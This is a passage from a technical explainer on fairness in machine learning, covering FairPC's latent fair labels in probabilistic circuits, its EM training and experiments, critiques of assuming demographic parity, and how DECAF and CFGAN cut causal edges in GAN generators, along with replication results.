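The third model is the forerunner of a structural approach. Verwer and Calders (2013), in *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models*, describe its hidden variable as a way to build in a belief about how discrimination entered the decisions, so that the modeller can reverse engineer those decisions. The model's weakness is its naive Bayes assumption. In a census table, education and occupation are related even among people with the same income, and a model that rules this out fits the data poorly.

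*Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2021) keeps the hidden label and drops the naive Bayes assumption. Its model, FairPC, is a probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products that computes a joint distribution.

### FairPC's two assumptions

Let D be the recorded label (Y in the earlier examples), X the features other than S, and D_f the latent fair decision. FairPC makes two assumptions:

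1. D_f ⊥ S. The fair decision satisfies demographic parity.
2. D ⊥ X | D_f, S. Once the fair decision and the group are fixed, the recorded label carries no further information about the features.

In the corresponding graph, S and D_f each have an arrow to X and an arrow to D, which gives

P(s, d_f, x, d) = P(s) · P(d_f) · P(x | s, d_f) · P(d | s, d_f)

The last factor describes the bias. For each group, it gives the chance of a positive record for people who deserve one and for people who don't. Choi and colleagues give the example of re-arrest, a biased record that courts' risk tools use as a stand-in for reoffending.

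To decide about a new person, the user computes P(D_f = 1 | x, s). The average of this score over everyone in group s is P(D_f = 1 | s), which the first assumption makes the same for both groups. Proxies can therefore stay in the model. In the chain S → B → Y, demographic parity required cutting the edge from B to Y, but FairPC can keep B because the same value of B can lead to different scores in the two groups. The guarantee of equal average scores assumes that the predictor takes S as an input and that people follow the model's distribution. Hiding S or fitting the features poorly can break it, and thresholding the scores can produce different decision rates even when the averages are equal.

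The second assumption restricts the kind of bias the model can represent. Suppose recruiters discriminate only against women with career gaps. The chance of a wrongful refusal then depends on a feature as well as sex, which FairPC rules out.

### Why the hidden label needs the second assumption

Without the second assumption, the only constraint on the observed columns in each group is

P(x, d | s) = P(D_f = 1) · P(x, d | s, D_f = 1) + P(D_f = 0) · P(x, d | s, D_f = 0)

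Any distribution can be written in this form, and there are many ways to do it. In their slides, Choi and colleagues take a combination of S, X and D with probability 0.2. The model could split it into 0.15 with D_f = 1 and 0.05 with D_f = 0, or put all 0.2 under D_f = 1. If it does the latter for every combination, everyone has D_f = 1 and the variable carries no information. The model could also set D_f at random, independently of S, X and D. All these versions have the same likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the observed data, so maximising likelihood does not favour a useful one.

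Under the second assumption, D_f must account for any association between features and labels within a group. If qualified women get more offers than unqualified women, D_f must be related to both qualifications and offers, so it can't be constant or assigned at random.

That narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't always leave just one. Take the hiring table, with the qualification as the only feature. Here are two accounts of the same 200 applicants:

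| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve an offer, of 100 men | 34 | 28 |
| Deserve an offer, of 100 women | 34 | 28 |
| Men with an undeserved offer | 0 | 6 |
| Women wrongly refused | 12 | 6 |

In both accounts, the wrongly refused women have the same mix of qualifications as the women who got offers. In the second account, the men with undeserved offers also have the same mix as the men without offers. Both accounts satisfy the two assumptions and match every count in the hiring table, so data on more applicants of the same kind would not show which is right.

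Counting parameters explains why. The model has ten free parameters: the shares of women and of deserving applicants, four offer rates and four qualification rates. The joint distribution of sex, qualification and offer has only seven. With two yes-or-no features that are independent given D_f and S, the model has 14 free parameters and the joint distribution has 15. With three, the counts are 18 and 31. This comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests a trade-off. The naive Bayes assumption helps to identify the hidden label but fits real features badly, while a model flexible enough to fit any features allows more than one possible hidden label.

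### Why the hidden label improves the fit

The simpler way to impose demographic parity is to force D ⊥ S, with no hidden variable. Choi and colleagues prove that FairPC can always fit at least as well. If D_f always equals D, then the second assumption holds automatically and the observed columns have the distribution

P(s, x, d) = P(s) · P(d) · P(x | s, d)

This is the general form of a distribution with D ⊥ S. FairPC therefore contains every model of the simpler type, so its best fit is at least as good as theirs.

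FairPC fits the data strictly better than the simpler model when the recorded labels violate parity. In the hiring data, the simpler model has to give men and women the same offer rate of 28%. FairPC can reproduce the recorded rates of 34% and 22%, because only the hidden label has to satisfy parity. The gain in average log-likelihood is about 0.009 per applicant, which equals the mutual information between sex and offers, a measure of their dependence. However, the better fit is not evidence that D_f is the fair decision, because both accounts in the table above achieve it.

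### Sums, products and four tied weights

A probabilistic circuit computes a distribution from the bottom up. Its leaves are simple distributions over one variable. A product node multiplies the values of its children, which makes their variables independent at that node. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children, with non-negative weights that add up to one, and so represents a mixture.

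Two conditions make the calculation easy, and *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines both in terms of a node's scope, the set of variables beneath it. A circuit is smooth if the children of every sum node have the same scope, and decomposable if the children of every product node have scopes that don't overlap. With normalised leaves, these conditions allow exact likelihoods, conditional probabilities and sampling.

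To remove an unobserved variable from a distribution, one adds up the probabilities over all its values. In a smooth, decomposable circuit, this addition passes down through the sum nodes to the leaves, and at each product node it affects only one child. The values of a normalised leaf distribution add up to one, so the user can set the leaves of every unobserved variable to 1 and evaluate the circuit once, in time proportional to its size. The same query is intractable in general for Bayesian networks. Choi and colleagues reject generative adversarial networks for FairPC because these networks need approximate inference or have no explicit likelihood, either of which breaks the fairness guarantee.

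In FairPC, the root is a sum node with four children, one for each combination of S and D_f. Each child is a product node that multiplies an indicator for its value of S, an indicator for its value of D_f, a distribution over D and a sub-circuit over X. An indicator is 1 when its variable has the stated value and 0 otherwise, so exactly one branch is active for any complete record.

This layout encodes the second assumption. Within a branch, S and D_f are fixed, and the product node multiplies a distribution over D by a distribution over X, so P(d, x | s, d_f) = P(d | s, d_f) · P(x | s, d_f) whatever the weights and sub-circuits are.

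The layout does not encode the first assumption. The four root weights are the joint probabilities of S and D_f, and they can be any non-negative numbers that add up to one. A product node with S under one child and D_f under the other would make them independent, but X would also have to go under one of those children. X would then be independent of either S or D_f, which is far too strong an assumption.

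Choi and colleagues tie the parameters instead. They write φ_s for P(S = 1) and φ_d for P(D_f = 1), and compute all four weights from these two numbers. The table below also lists the values from their synthetic experiments, in which S = 1 is the minority group, φ_s = 0.3 and φ_d = 0.5.

| Branch | Weight | Value | P(D = 1) in the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, D_f = 1 | θ1 = φ_s · φ_d | 0.15 | 0.8 |
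| S = 1, D_f = 0 | θ2 = φ_s(1 − φ_d) | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| S = 0, D_f = 1 | θ3 = (1 − φ_s)φ_d | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| S = 0, D_f = 0 | θ4 = (1 − φ_s)(1 − φ_d) | 0.35 | 0.4 |

Adding weights recovers the two parameters, φ_s = θ1 + θ2 and φ_d = θ1 + θ3. The paper misprints the second identity as θ1 + θ2, which would make the two parameters equal.

The share of deserving people is θ1 / (θ1 + θ2) in the minority and θ3 / (θ3 + θ4) in the majority, and both equal φ_d. This is true for any values of φ_s and φ_d, so D_f ⊥ S holds at every step of training and afterwards. Untied weights have three degrees of freedom and give independence only where θ1 · θ4 = θ2 · θ3. Tying them leaves two degrees of freedom, and every choice then satisfies that equation. Choi and colleagues note that the method extends easily to several sensitive attributes with more than two values.

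### From a biased label to a fair one

The last column of the table describes labels that favour the majority. Deserving people get a positive record 90% of the time in the majority and 80% in the minority, and undeserving people get one 40% and 10% of the time. The recorded rates are

P(D = 1 | S = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

P(D = 1 | S = 0) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

The records thus have a gap of 20 percentage points, although half of each group deserves a positive label.

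Bayes' rule gives the chance that a positive label is deserved:

P(D_f = 1 | D = 1, S = 1) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89

P(D_f = 1 | D = 1, S = 0) = 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69

A positive record is stronger evidence of merit for someone in the minority, because few undeserving people in that group get one. After a negative record, the chance that a person is deserving is 0.18 in the minority and 0.14 in the majority. The majority's labels are wrong more often (25% against 15%), but most of those errors favour the person labelled.

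Two evaluations of the circuit produce the same figures. The first fixes S = 1 and D = 1, sets the other leaves to 1, and returns 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.135. The second also fixes D_f = 1, which leaves only the first branch and returns 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The ratio is 0.12 / 0.135 ≈ 0.89.

### Learning with expected flows

If the data were complete, training would only require counting. FairPC's circuits are also deterministic, which means that at most one child of any sum node has a non-zero value for a complete record. Each complete record therefore follows one set of edges through the circuit. An edge's flow is the number of records that use it, and its best weight is its flow divided by the total flow leaving the same sum node.

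Because D_f is missing from every record, Choi and colleagues use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the missing values and refitting the parameters. They replace each flow with an expected flow, in which a record counts fractionally towards every edge it might have used.

Suppose the parameters are those in the table and a minority applicant has a negative label but features that are twice as likely among deserving applicants as among undeserving ones. The two minority branches have equal weights, so the odds that the applicant is deserving are 0.2 × 2 to 0.9 × 1, or 4 to 9. The applicant's record therefore adds 0.31 to the expected flow into the deserving branch and 0.69 to the expected flow into the undeserving one.

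One upward and one downward pass through the circuit give a record's expected flows for all edges. The new weight on the edge from sum node n to child c is

θ_new(n, c) = EF(n, c) / Σ EF(n, c′)

where the sum runs over all children c′ of n. Choi and colleagues prove that this is exactly one EM step.

The tied weights at the root need a slightly different update. The root's contribution to the expected log-likelihood is the sum, over its four branches, of the expected flow into the branch times the logarithm of its weight. Substituting the tied forms splits this sum into one part that contains only φ_s and another that contains only φ_d. If F1 to F4 are the expected flows and N is the number of records, the maximum is at φ_s = (F1 + F2) / N and φ_d = (F1 + F3) / N. The update pools both groups when it estimates the share of deserving people, so the bias probabilities must account for any remaining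 difference in recorded labels.

EM never lowers the likelihood, but the solution it reaches can depend on where it starts. For example, swapping the two values of D_f throughout the model gives the same likelihood but the opposite decisions. Choi and colleagues therefore start from D_f = D, reasoning that the fair decision should equal the recorded one if the records are already fair, and should otherwise stay as close to it as fairness allows. The starting probabilities have to be slightly above 0 or below 1. If P(D = 1 | D_f = 0, S) were exactly zero, every positive record would get D_f = 1 with certainty, and the next update would leave the probability at zero.

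The synthetic experiments confirm that the starting point matters. With ten features, random starts and the informed start reached almost the same average log-likelihood (−7.024 and −7.022). But some of the random runs exchanged the values of D_f in the majority group only, which gave estimates of P(D = 1 | D_f = 0, S = 0) close to 1.0 when the true value was 0.4. This can happen because the synthetic data uses φ_d = 0.5. Exchanging the values in one group changes its share of deserving people from φ_d to 1 − φ_d, which normally breaks the tie between the groups but has no effect at 0.5.

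The builder fixes the top layers and learns only the structure over X. Choi and colleagues use an existing search algorithm, Strudel, which starts from a tree that links each feature to those most strongly related to it. At each step, it picks the edge with the highest flow and the variable with the strongest dependence on the others, then splits the edge into separate sub-circuits for that variable's values. These splits cannot affect the two independences because they occur inside the sub-circuits over X. After the search, EM refits all the parameters. The same procedure works when other columns have missing entries.

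### Experiments on real and synthetic data

Choi and colleagues tested FairPC on three public datasets. COMPAS, which is used to predict reoffending, has 60,843 records, with ethnicity as S. Adult (32,561 records) and German Credit (1,000 records) both use sex as S. The table compares FairPC with a circuit that forces D ⊥ S and with two of Calders and Verwer's models. It gives the average log-likelihood of test records (higher is better) and the score gap, which is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

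| | COMPAS: fit | COMPAS: gap | Adult: fit | Adult: gap | German: fit | German: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairPC | −3.919 | 0.009 | −5.962 | 0.028 | −11.422 | 0.056 |
| Circuit forcing D ⊥ S | −3.922 | 0.024 | −5.980 | 0.084 | −11.454 | 0.050 |
| Naive Bayes, hidden label | −4.210 | 0.036 | −6.515 | 0.132 | −11.999 | 0.081 |
| Two naive Bayes models | −4.228 | 0.057 | −6.764 | 0.205 | −12.207 | 0.064 |

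Of the four models, FairPC had the best fit on all three datasets and the smallest gap on COMPAS and Adult. Replacing naive Bayes with a circuit improved the fit far more than adding a hidden label did. D_f ⊥ S holds exactly in the model, but the gaps are not zero because real test records don't follow the model's distribution exactly.

Ordinary classifiers trained with fairness constraints were stronger competitors. On Adult, all three that Choi and colleagues tried had smaller gaps than FairPC. One of them, from *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), reweights the training records to approximate unbiased labels. It had a gap of 0.007 and an F1 score of 0.709, against 0.028 and 0.674 for FairPC. (The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found.) FairPC was slightly more accurate, at 82.2% against 80.3%.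 On COMPAS, FairPC's F1 score of 0.868 was well above the classifiers' 0.699 to 0.769, with a similar or smaller gap.

Choi and colleagues report that their German Credit estimates were too noisy for a statistically significant conclusion about the trade-off between performance and fairness, even for their two trivial baselines, a random predictor and an unconstrained logistic regression. The difference in fit between FairPC and the circuit without a hidden label was not significant either (p = 0.33). However, FairPC agreed with the recorded labels less often than the three classifiers did (64.7% against about 71%), a significant difference in the paper's pairwise tests.

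Because the method assumes that the recorded labels are biased, agreement with them is a poor measure of its success. Choi and colleagues therefore also generated data from fair circuits, with 10 to 30 features and the bias probabilities in the table above, so that they knew every fair label. FairPC's accuracy on these labels was about 0.17 higher than that of a logistic regression with a fairness constraint. The two models without a hidden label always favoured the majority, while the gaps for the two models with a hidden label were scattered around zero. With 20 features, FairPC's log-likelihood was −12.755, against −12.476 for the true distribution and −13.592 for naive Bayes with a hidden label.

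These data satisfy both of FairPC's assumptions by design. The experiment shows that the learning algorithm can recover a hidden label when the assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real decisions.

### Parity as an assumption

The main objection to FairPC is that it assumes parity in the fair labels and then attributes every difference in the recorded labels to bias. The hiring table satisfies conditional parity, but FairPC would still infer that the firm had wrongly refused some women or hired some men. That inference follows from D_f ⊥ S and the gap in offers, and nothing in the applicants' records could change it.

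On the Adult dataset, the learned parameters imply that about 60% of women with a positive fair label have a recorded income of $50,000 or less. This figure is fairly consistent across different splits of the data. But the dataset records what people earned, not someone's judgement of them, so a "wrong" label can only mean that these women would have earned more in a fairer world, which can't be tested with census data.

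*BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) calls Calders and Verwer's use of parity as a constraint a "self-fulfilling prophecy". One of its examples is a health system that uses past spending to decide which patients need help. Black patients in the United States spend less on care at the same level of illness, so spending understates their needs. But they are also less healthy on average, for socio-economic reasons. A model that assumed both groups were equally healthy would correct part of the bias but still understate Black patients' needs.

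FairPC fixes the relation between the hidden variable and S, and learns how the bias works. BaBE does the reverse. It takes the bias mechanism from outside knowledge, such as a study with detailed medical tests, and uses EM to learn how the hidden variable differs between groups. This variable is the legitimate basis for a decision, such as actual health, and BaBE aims for conditional parity or equal opportunity.

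For example, suppose an outside study has established the four probabilities in the synthetic bias table, and the recorded positive rates are 0.45 in the minority and 0.75 in the majority. Solving 0.1 + 0.7q = 0.45 gives a deserving share q of 0.5 for the minority, and solving 0.4 + 0.5q = 0.75 gives 0.7 for the majority. So the groups differ in merit as well as in treatment. FairPC would impose a single share on both groups and adjust the bias probabilities to fit the data.

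FairPC is a reasonable choice for builders who adopt demographic parity on principle, or because a rule requires it, and so don't need the data to confirm it. D_f lets them apply parity while departing as little as possible from the recorded decisions. The model also makes the implied bias explicit. If it attributes the gap in offers to 12 wrongly refused women, the firm can reread refused applicants' files and judge whether that is plausible. But D_f should then be described as the decision that parity implies, not as a finding about who deserved an offer.

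Other models with hidden labels make similar assumptions. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) uses a latent target label to express several group criteria, including demographic parity, in one framework. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) uses a deep latent-variable model to learn, from biased labels, a representation that is independent of S. Its theory requires the true label, S and the noise to be pairwise independent, and the observed features and label to determine all three exactly. Later work on circuits has moved towards checking finished models, as in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022).

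### Knowledge of the bias from outside the data

Recent studies give further reasons to model the label's bias directly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that changing positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group's training data affected fairness much more than reducing the number of examples from that group. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which imposing demographic parity or equalised odds on biased labels failed to correct the bias and could reduce performance for most subgroups.

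*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four bias probabilities as FairPC, but writes them as rules in a probabilistic logic language. A neural network predicts the fair label. For each group, the rules give one probability that a fair positive is recorded as a negative, and another that a fair negative is recorded as a positive. Training compares the result with the recorded labels, and the user can then discard the rules and keep the network. Adriaensen and colleagues warn that if the bias probabilities are learned jointly with the network, the best classifier can't be identified, as in the two accounts of the hiring table. They instead set the probabilities from domain knowledge or from a small sample with both fair and recorded labels.

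If the probabilities are known, the fair label no longer has to satisfy parity. In simulations where the true label depended on S, the method reproduced the legitimate difference between the groups and removed only the added bias, while the comparison methods removed the whole difference. An incorrect estimate of the bias lowered accuracy, but small errors had little effect.

Real datasets rarely have both biased and fair labels. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, created one that does from records of students' habits and exam results. They asked people to predict the results from limited information, in an experiment designed to elicit stereotypes about boys. The predictions serve as biased labels and the exam results as fair ones. The results are fair only in the sense that every student had the chance to take the exam, since discrimination might have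 affected how well they were prepared. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) reports that some methods that do well on the usual tests do not necessarily do well against these fair labels.

Adriaensen and colleagues tested their method on the 856 students in this dataset, taking the bias probabilities as known. The method predicted the exam results better than the other fairness methods and came close to the actual difference between boys and girls. When they scored the methods against the biased labels instead, the others appeared better. Ruling out undeserved passes improved the results further, perhaps because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, too few to estimate that kind of bias well. A network trained directly on the exam results still did better than their method, probably because the annotators had other biases that the four probabilities don't describe.

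Many decisions reveal the true outcome for only some people. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what such data can show about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A lender, for example, observes repayment only for the loans it grants. It can use those loans to estimate how often it approved people who then defaulted, but it can't directly observe which of the people it refused would have repaid.

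## Cutting inputs in a neural generator with one network per variable

FairPC's guarantee comes from tied weights in a model that computes exact probabilities. Many neural generators only produce samples, and none of their weights represents the probability of S or Y, so they have no comparable weights to tie. But the builder can still control which inputs each part of the network receives.

### Why an ordinary GAN has no edge to remove

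A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an artificial record. The discriminator D takes a record and estimates the probability that it is real. With x standing for a real record, the two networks compete over the value

V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training updates the discriminator to raise V by separating real records from artificial ones, and the generator to lower V by making the two harder to tell apart.

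An ordinary generator computes all columns at once from the same noise, through the same hidden layers. If women get fewer offers in its output, it is because the noise values that produce "woman" also tend to produce "no offer". The network doesn't compute the offer from sex, so there is no connection between the two to delete. Deleting connections in the hidden layers would change other columns as well.

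### One network per column

DECAF, the generator by van Breugel and colleagues, computes the columns one at a time, parents before children:

x̂ᵢ = Gᵢ(parents of column i, zᵢ)

Here Gᵢ is the network for column i and zᵢ is that column's independent noise. In the hiring example, the graph has arrows from sex to qualification and from both to the offer. So the generator first draws sex from noise alone, then computes the qualification from sex and fresh noise, and then computes the offer from sex, the qualification and more fresh noise.

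The graph's independences hold in this generator for any weights. Once a column's parents are fixed, only its own noise can change its value, and that noise is independent of the columns generated before it. In practice, DECAF's column networks share their hidden layers, but this doesn't create a dependence, because the weights are the same for every record and each column is calculated only from its own parents and noise.

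Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe an earlier model, CausalGAN, that connected a generator's sub-networks according to a causal graph in order to sample the effects of interventions. DECAF later used the same kind of structure to remove unfair influences.

The discriminator has no such structure and judges whole records. Van Breugel and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution under three conditions:

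1. The data distribution factorises along the graph.
2. Both networks have enough capacity.
3. At every step, the discriminator reaches its optimum for the current generator before the generator changes.

They acknowledge that these conditions are not fully met in practice. With finite data, the generator may converge to the distribution of the sample instead of the population, and a network of limited size may be unable to represent the required conditional distribution. The third condition is also only approximate in their experiments, which update the discriminator ten times for each generator update. The theorem also describes the generator before any inputs are cut.

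### Following one applicant through a cut

DECAF cuts edges after training. To remove the edge from sex to the offer, the builder keeps every weight unchanged and gives the offer network a surrogate value for sex that is independent of the rest of the record. One trained generator can therefore produce tables for several fairness criteria. In the code that Kyono and van Breugel published as *DECAF (DEbiasing CAusal Fairness)*, the user lists the edges to remove in a single variable.

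Suppose the firm makes offers to 60% of its qualified men, 40% of its qualified women, 20% of its unqualified men and none of its unqualified women. As before, it has 100 applicants of each sex, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Assume the generator has learned these rates exactly. Let each noise value be a number between 0 and 1, and let each network return "yes" when its noise value is below the probability it has learned.

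The generator draws a woman. Her noise value for qualification is 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.30, so she is qualified. Her noise value for the offer is 0.45. Without a cut, the offer network receives "woman, qualified" and applies a threshold of 0.40, so she gets no offer.

With the cut, the generator draws a surrogate sex that only the offer network uses. If the surrogate is "man", the threshold is 0.60 and she gets an offer. The released record is "woman, qualified, offer", without the surrogate. If the surrogate is "woman", she gets no offer, but neither would a qualified man with the same noise and surrogate. The surrogate is "man" half the time, so qualified applicants of either sex get offers at a rate of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%.

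The next table compares this with two alternatives. One gives the offer network the fixed value "man" for everybody, and the other trains a new generator with no edge from sex to the offer.

| | Qualified men | Qualified women | Unqualified men | Unqualified women | All men | All women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 44% | 12% |
| Surrogate drawn at random | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 34% | 22% |
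| Surrogate fixed at "man" | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 44% | 32% |
| Trained without the edge | 53% | 53% | 7% | 7% | 35% | 21% |

All three remove the direct influence of sex, but retraining also changes the influence of the qualification. In the firm's records, the qualification raises the chance of an offer by 40 percentage points for both men and women. Both kinds of surrogate preserve this figure, while the retrained model raises it to 46 points, because most qualified applicants are men and the qualification now partly stands in for sex. Van Breugel and colleagues make this argument against simply deleting the sensitive column. In their example, postcode becomes more strongly related to loans once race is hidden.

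### Random and fixed surrogates

A random surrogate is a value drawn from the removed parent's marginal distribution, its distribution in the whole table. Van Breugel and colleagues use this kind in their main experiments because they can use it without knowing how the bias works. It also preserves more variety in the generated column, since different records receive different surrogate values.

They argue for fixed surrogates because random ones still harm people. If a lender has refused loans to one group, a generator with random surrogates refuses some applicants from every group, whenever the surrogate drawn is the disadvantaged group. This no longer discriminates between groups, but these people still lose a loan for no good reason. Fixing the surrogate to the advantaged group treats everyone as a member of that group.

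An experiment compared the two kinds of surrogate on credit data with added refusals for one ethnic group. Both kinds removed the direct influence of ethnicity. Random surrogates gave lower precision, measured against the data before the refusals were added. Recall and ranking accuracy were also lower, but the error bars overlapped.

A fixed surrogate also changes the overall rate of positive outcomes. In the hiring example, it raises offers from 56 to 76, which would be wrong for a firm with 56 jobs. It suits cases where the builder knows that the bias consisted of rejecting people who should have been accepted, and where positive outcomes aren't limited in number.

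### Combinations that never occurred in training

Golob and colleagues point out the main technical weakness of cutting after training: the network may receive combinations of parent values that were absent from its training data. In the Adult dataset, about two thirds of the people are men, and practically everyone whose family relationship is "husband" is a man. If the builder cuts the edge from sex to income and draws surrogate values for sex at random, the income network receives "woman, husband" for about a third of husbands.

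The network learns almost nothing during training about what to return in this case. The discriminator compares whole records, so it can correct the income network only for combinations that the generator produces during training. Even a generator that matched the data distribution could return anything for a combination with zero probability. The theorem for CausalGAN, as Xu, Wu and colleagues report it, excludes this problem by requiring every combination of values to have a positive probability, a condition that the Adult dataset is far from meeting.

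Cutting several edges makes the problem worse if each surrogate is drawn from its own marginal distribution, because the surrogates can then contradict each other. On the Adult dataset, the conditional cut replaces sex, marital status and relationship, so the income network can receive "never married" together with "husband".

The fairness guarantee still holds. Because the surrogate is independent of the record, men and women with the same remaining inputs are equally likely to receive whatever the network returns for "woman, husband". But the network's errors distort the relation between income and the inputs that the builder meant to keep. If the affected column has children in the graph, the errors also spread to them.

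Drawing the surrogate from its distribution given the remaining parents avoids the unseen combinations, since husbands then nearly always get the surrogate "man", but it brings back the proxy effect. Averaging over that distribution gives the same rates as training without the edge, 53% and 7% in the hiring example. The builder has to choose between running the network on combinations missing from the training data and letting the remaining columns act as proxies for the removed one.

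### The published experiments

Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF on Adult, with sex as S and income as Y, using the three sets of cuts described earlier. They trained a small neural network on each synthetic table and tested it on 2,000 held-out real records. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

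| Training data | Parity gap | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.180 | 0.807 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| DECAF, no cut | 0.198 | 0.781 | 0.780 | 0.920 |
| Unawareness cut | 0.054 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.925 |
| Conditional cut | 0.039 | 0.769 | 0.743 | 0.875 |
| Parity cut | 0.001 | 0.672 | 0.781 | 0.881 |

On these figures, the first two cuts reduce AUROC only slightly. The conditional cut removes four fifths of the gap and lowers AUROC by about 0.01 compared with the uncut generator. The parity cut removes almost the whole gap but lowers AUROC by 0.11, which is unsurprising because it leaves income with at most age, race and native country as parents.

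FairGAN, which uses a second discriminator instead of a graph, reached a similar AUROC (0.766) with a larger gap (0.097). An ordinary GAN with no fairness mechanism had a gap of only 0.089, but its AUROC was 0.567, which suggests it had learned little about income, including how income differs between the sexes.

The results give mixed support to the argument against deleting the sensitive column. When van Breugel and colleagues trained DECAF without the sex column, precision was 0.717 and recall was 0.839, both lower than with the unawareness cut. But the parity gap was 0.044, slightly smaller than the 0.054 with the cut, so there was no sign of a stronger proxy effect.

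The second experiment used the same credit approval data, with the refusals added at a chosen probability. A search algorithm supplied the graph, with age and ethnicity constrained to have no causes. The evaluation measured the classifiers' AUROC for the disadvantaged group on the data without the added refusals.

| Training data | Parity gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DECAF, no cut | 0.511 | 0.713 |
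| DECAF, unawareness cut | 0.099 | 0.877 |
| DECAF, parity cut | 0.011 | 0.875 |
| Ordinary GAN (Wasserstein version), ethnicity column deleted | 0.406 | 0.814 |

In this experiment, the cuts raise AUROC because they remove the added refusals, which count as errors against the test data. Deleting the column fails badly because it leaves the proxies in place. The experiment is a best case, though, since the builders knew exactly where the bias had entered and had correct labels to test against. The dataset also had only 379 records.

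### Replication and later re-runs

A published replication, *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF*, repeated both experiments. The official code was incomplete, so the replicators had to rewrite or add large sections. They reproduced most of the data quality results for Adult. Their fairness results generally matched the original paper's, but they did not consider the numbers comparable in either absolute or relative terms. They failed to reproduce the credit experiment, though they had changed its set-up considerably and warned against a direct comparison. They also found that the original paper's method and concepts could be interpreted in several ways, which made it hard to be confident that they had reproduced the right thing.

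Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy for Fair and Private Data*, cite the replication as criticism of DECAF for doing little to reduce unfairness. The replicators were milder in their own summary, writing that such methods have great potential.

Two more sets of results help show where the disagreement lies. lone17 did an undated re-run in *Data Utility Improvement Experiment for DECAF*, a personal project that adapts the replication's code. Golob and colleagues averaged DECAF's results with those of three variants, two of which add privacy protection. The table shows the results for Adult.

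| | Published: gap | Published: AUROC | lone17: gap | lone17: AUROC | Golob: gap | Golob: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.198 | 0.781 | 0.347 | 0.729 | 0.164 | 0.770 |
| Unawareness cut | 0.054 | 0.765 | 0.297 | 0.732 | 0.144 | 0.762 |
| Conditional cut | 0.039 | 0.769 | 0.041 | 0.551 | 0.036 | 0.612 |
| Parity cut | 0.001 | 0.672 | 0.016 | 0.518 | 0.018 | 0.535 |

The classifiers and choices of S differ across the three sets of results, so the levels are not directly comparable, but the patterns can be compared. In all three, the conditional and parity cuts leave a small gap. The unawareness cut removes 73% of the gap in the published results but less than 15% in the two later sets. The later figures are easier to reconcile with the graph. After the unawareness cut, income still depends on marital status and relationship, which are both closely related to sex, so one would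 expect much of the gap to remain.

They also differ on how much the conditional cut lowers AUROC. The published loss is 0.012, while the later losses are 0.178 and 0.158. A builder who relied on the published table would expect almost no loss and might get a classifier not much better than guessing.

Part of this loss probably arises because the networks receive combinations of parent values that were absent from the training data. Golob and colleagues compared generators that cut edges after training with generators that exclude the forbidden links before training. Averaged over Adult and a dataset on reoffending, the conditional cut reduced the parity gap by about 0.03 per removed edge in both groups of generators, but it lowered AUROC by 0.033 per edge when made after training and by 0.014 when made before. They attribute the difference to the networks having to extrapolate. However,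 the two groups also use different kinds of model and different graphs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the cut is made. A better test would train the same architecture with and without the edge.

DECAF also had trouble reproducing the data with no inputs cut. Golob and colleagues measured the distance between real and synthetic distributions over pairs of columns, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. DECAF scored 0.597 on Adult, where the best of their ten generators scored 0.047. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees convergence only under ideal training, but it does mean that we can infer little about the quality of DECAF's tables from the fairness of its structure.

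### Shared parameters in CFGAN

Xu, Wu and colleagues' CFGAN also has one network per column, but it uses two generators. The first follows the causal graph and produces the table for release. The second represents an intervention on S by omitting the arrows into S and replacing the network for S with a constant, 1 or 0.

The two generators share the same parameters and noise for every other column, so the second generator can produce the same applicant as a man and as a woman. The applicant in the hiring example has noise of 0.25 for the qualification and 0.45 for the offer. As a woman, she is qualified but gets no offer. With S set to "man", both thresholds are 0.60, so the applicant is qualified and gets an offer.

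The offer can still depend on sex, because the edge from S to Y stays in both generators. CFGAN uses two discriminators. The first compares real records with records from the first generator, and the second promotes fairness by learning to distinguish the outcomes under S = 1 from those under S = 0. The training objective adds the second discriminator's term to the first's with a weight λ, so users can trade fairness against fidelity. In the terms used earlier, CFGAN enforces fairness with a penalty, and its structure only supplies the quantity to penalise.

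The second discriminator never receives the table for release, so the penalty affects the first generator only through the parameters that the two generators share. If their parameters were separate, training could make the second generator fair and leave the first unchanged.

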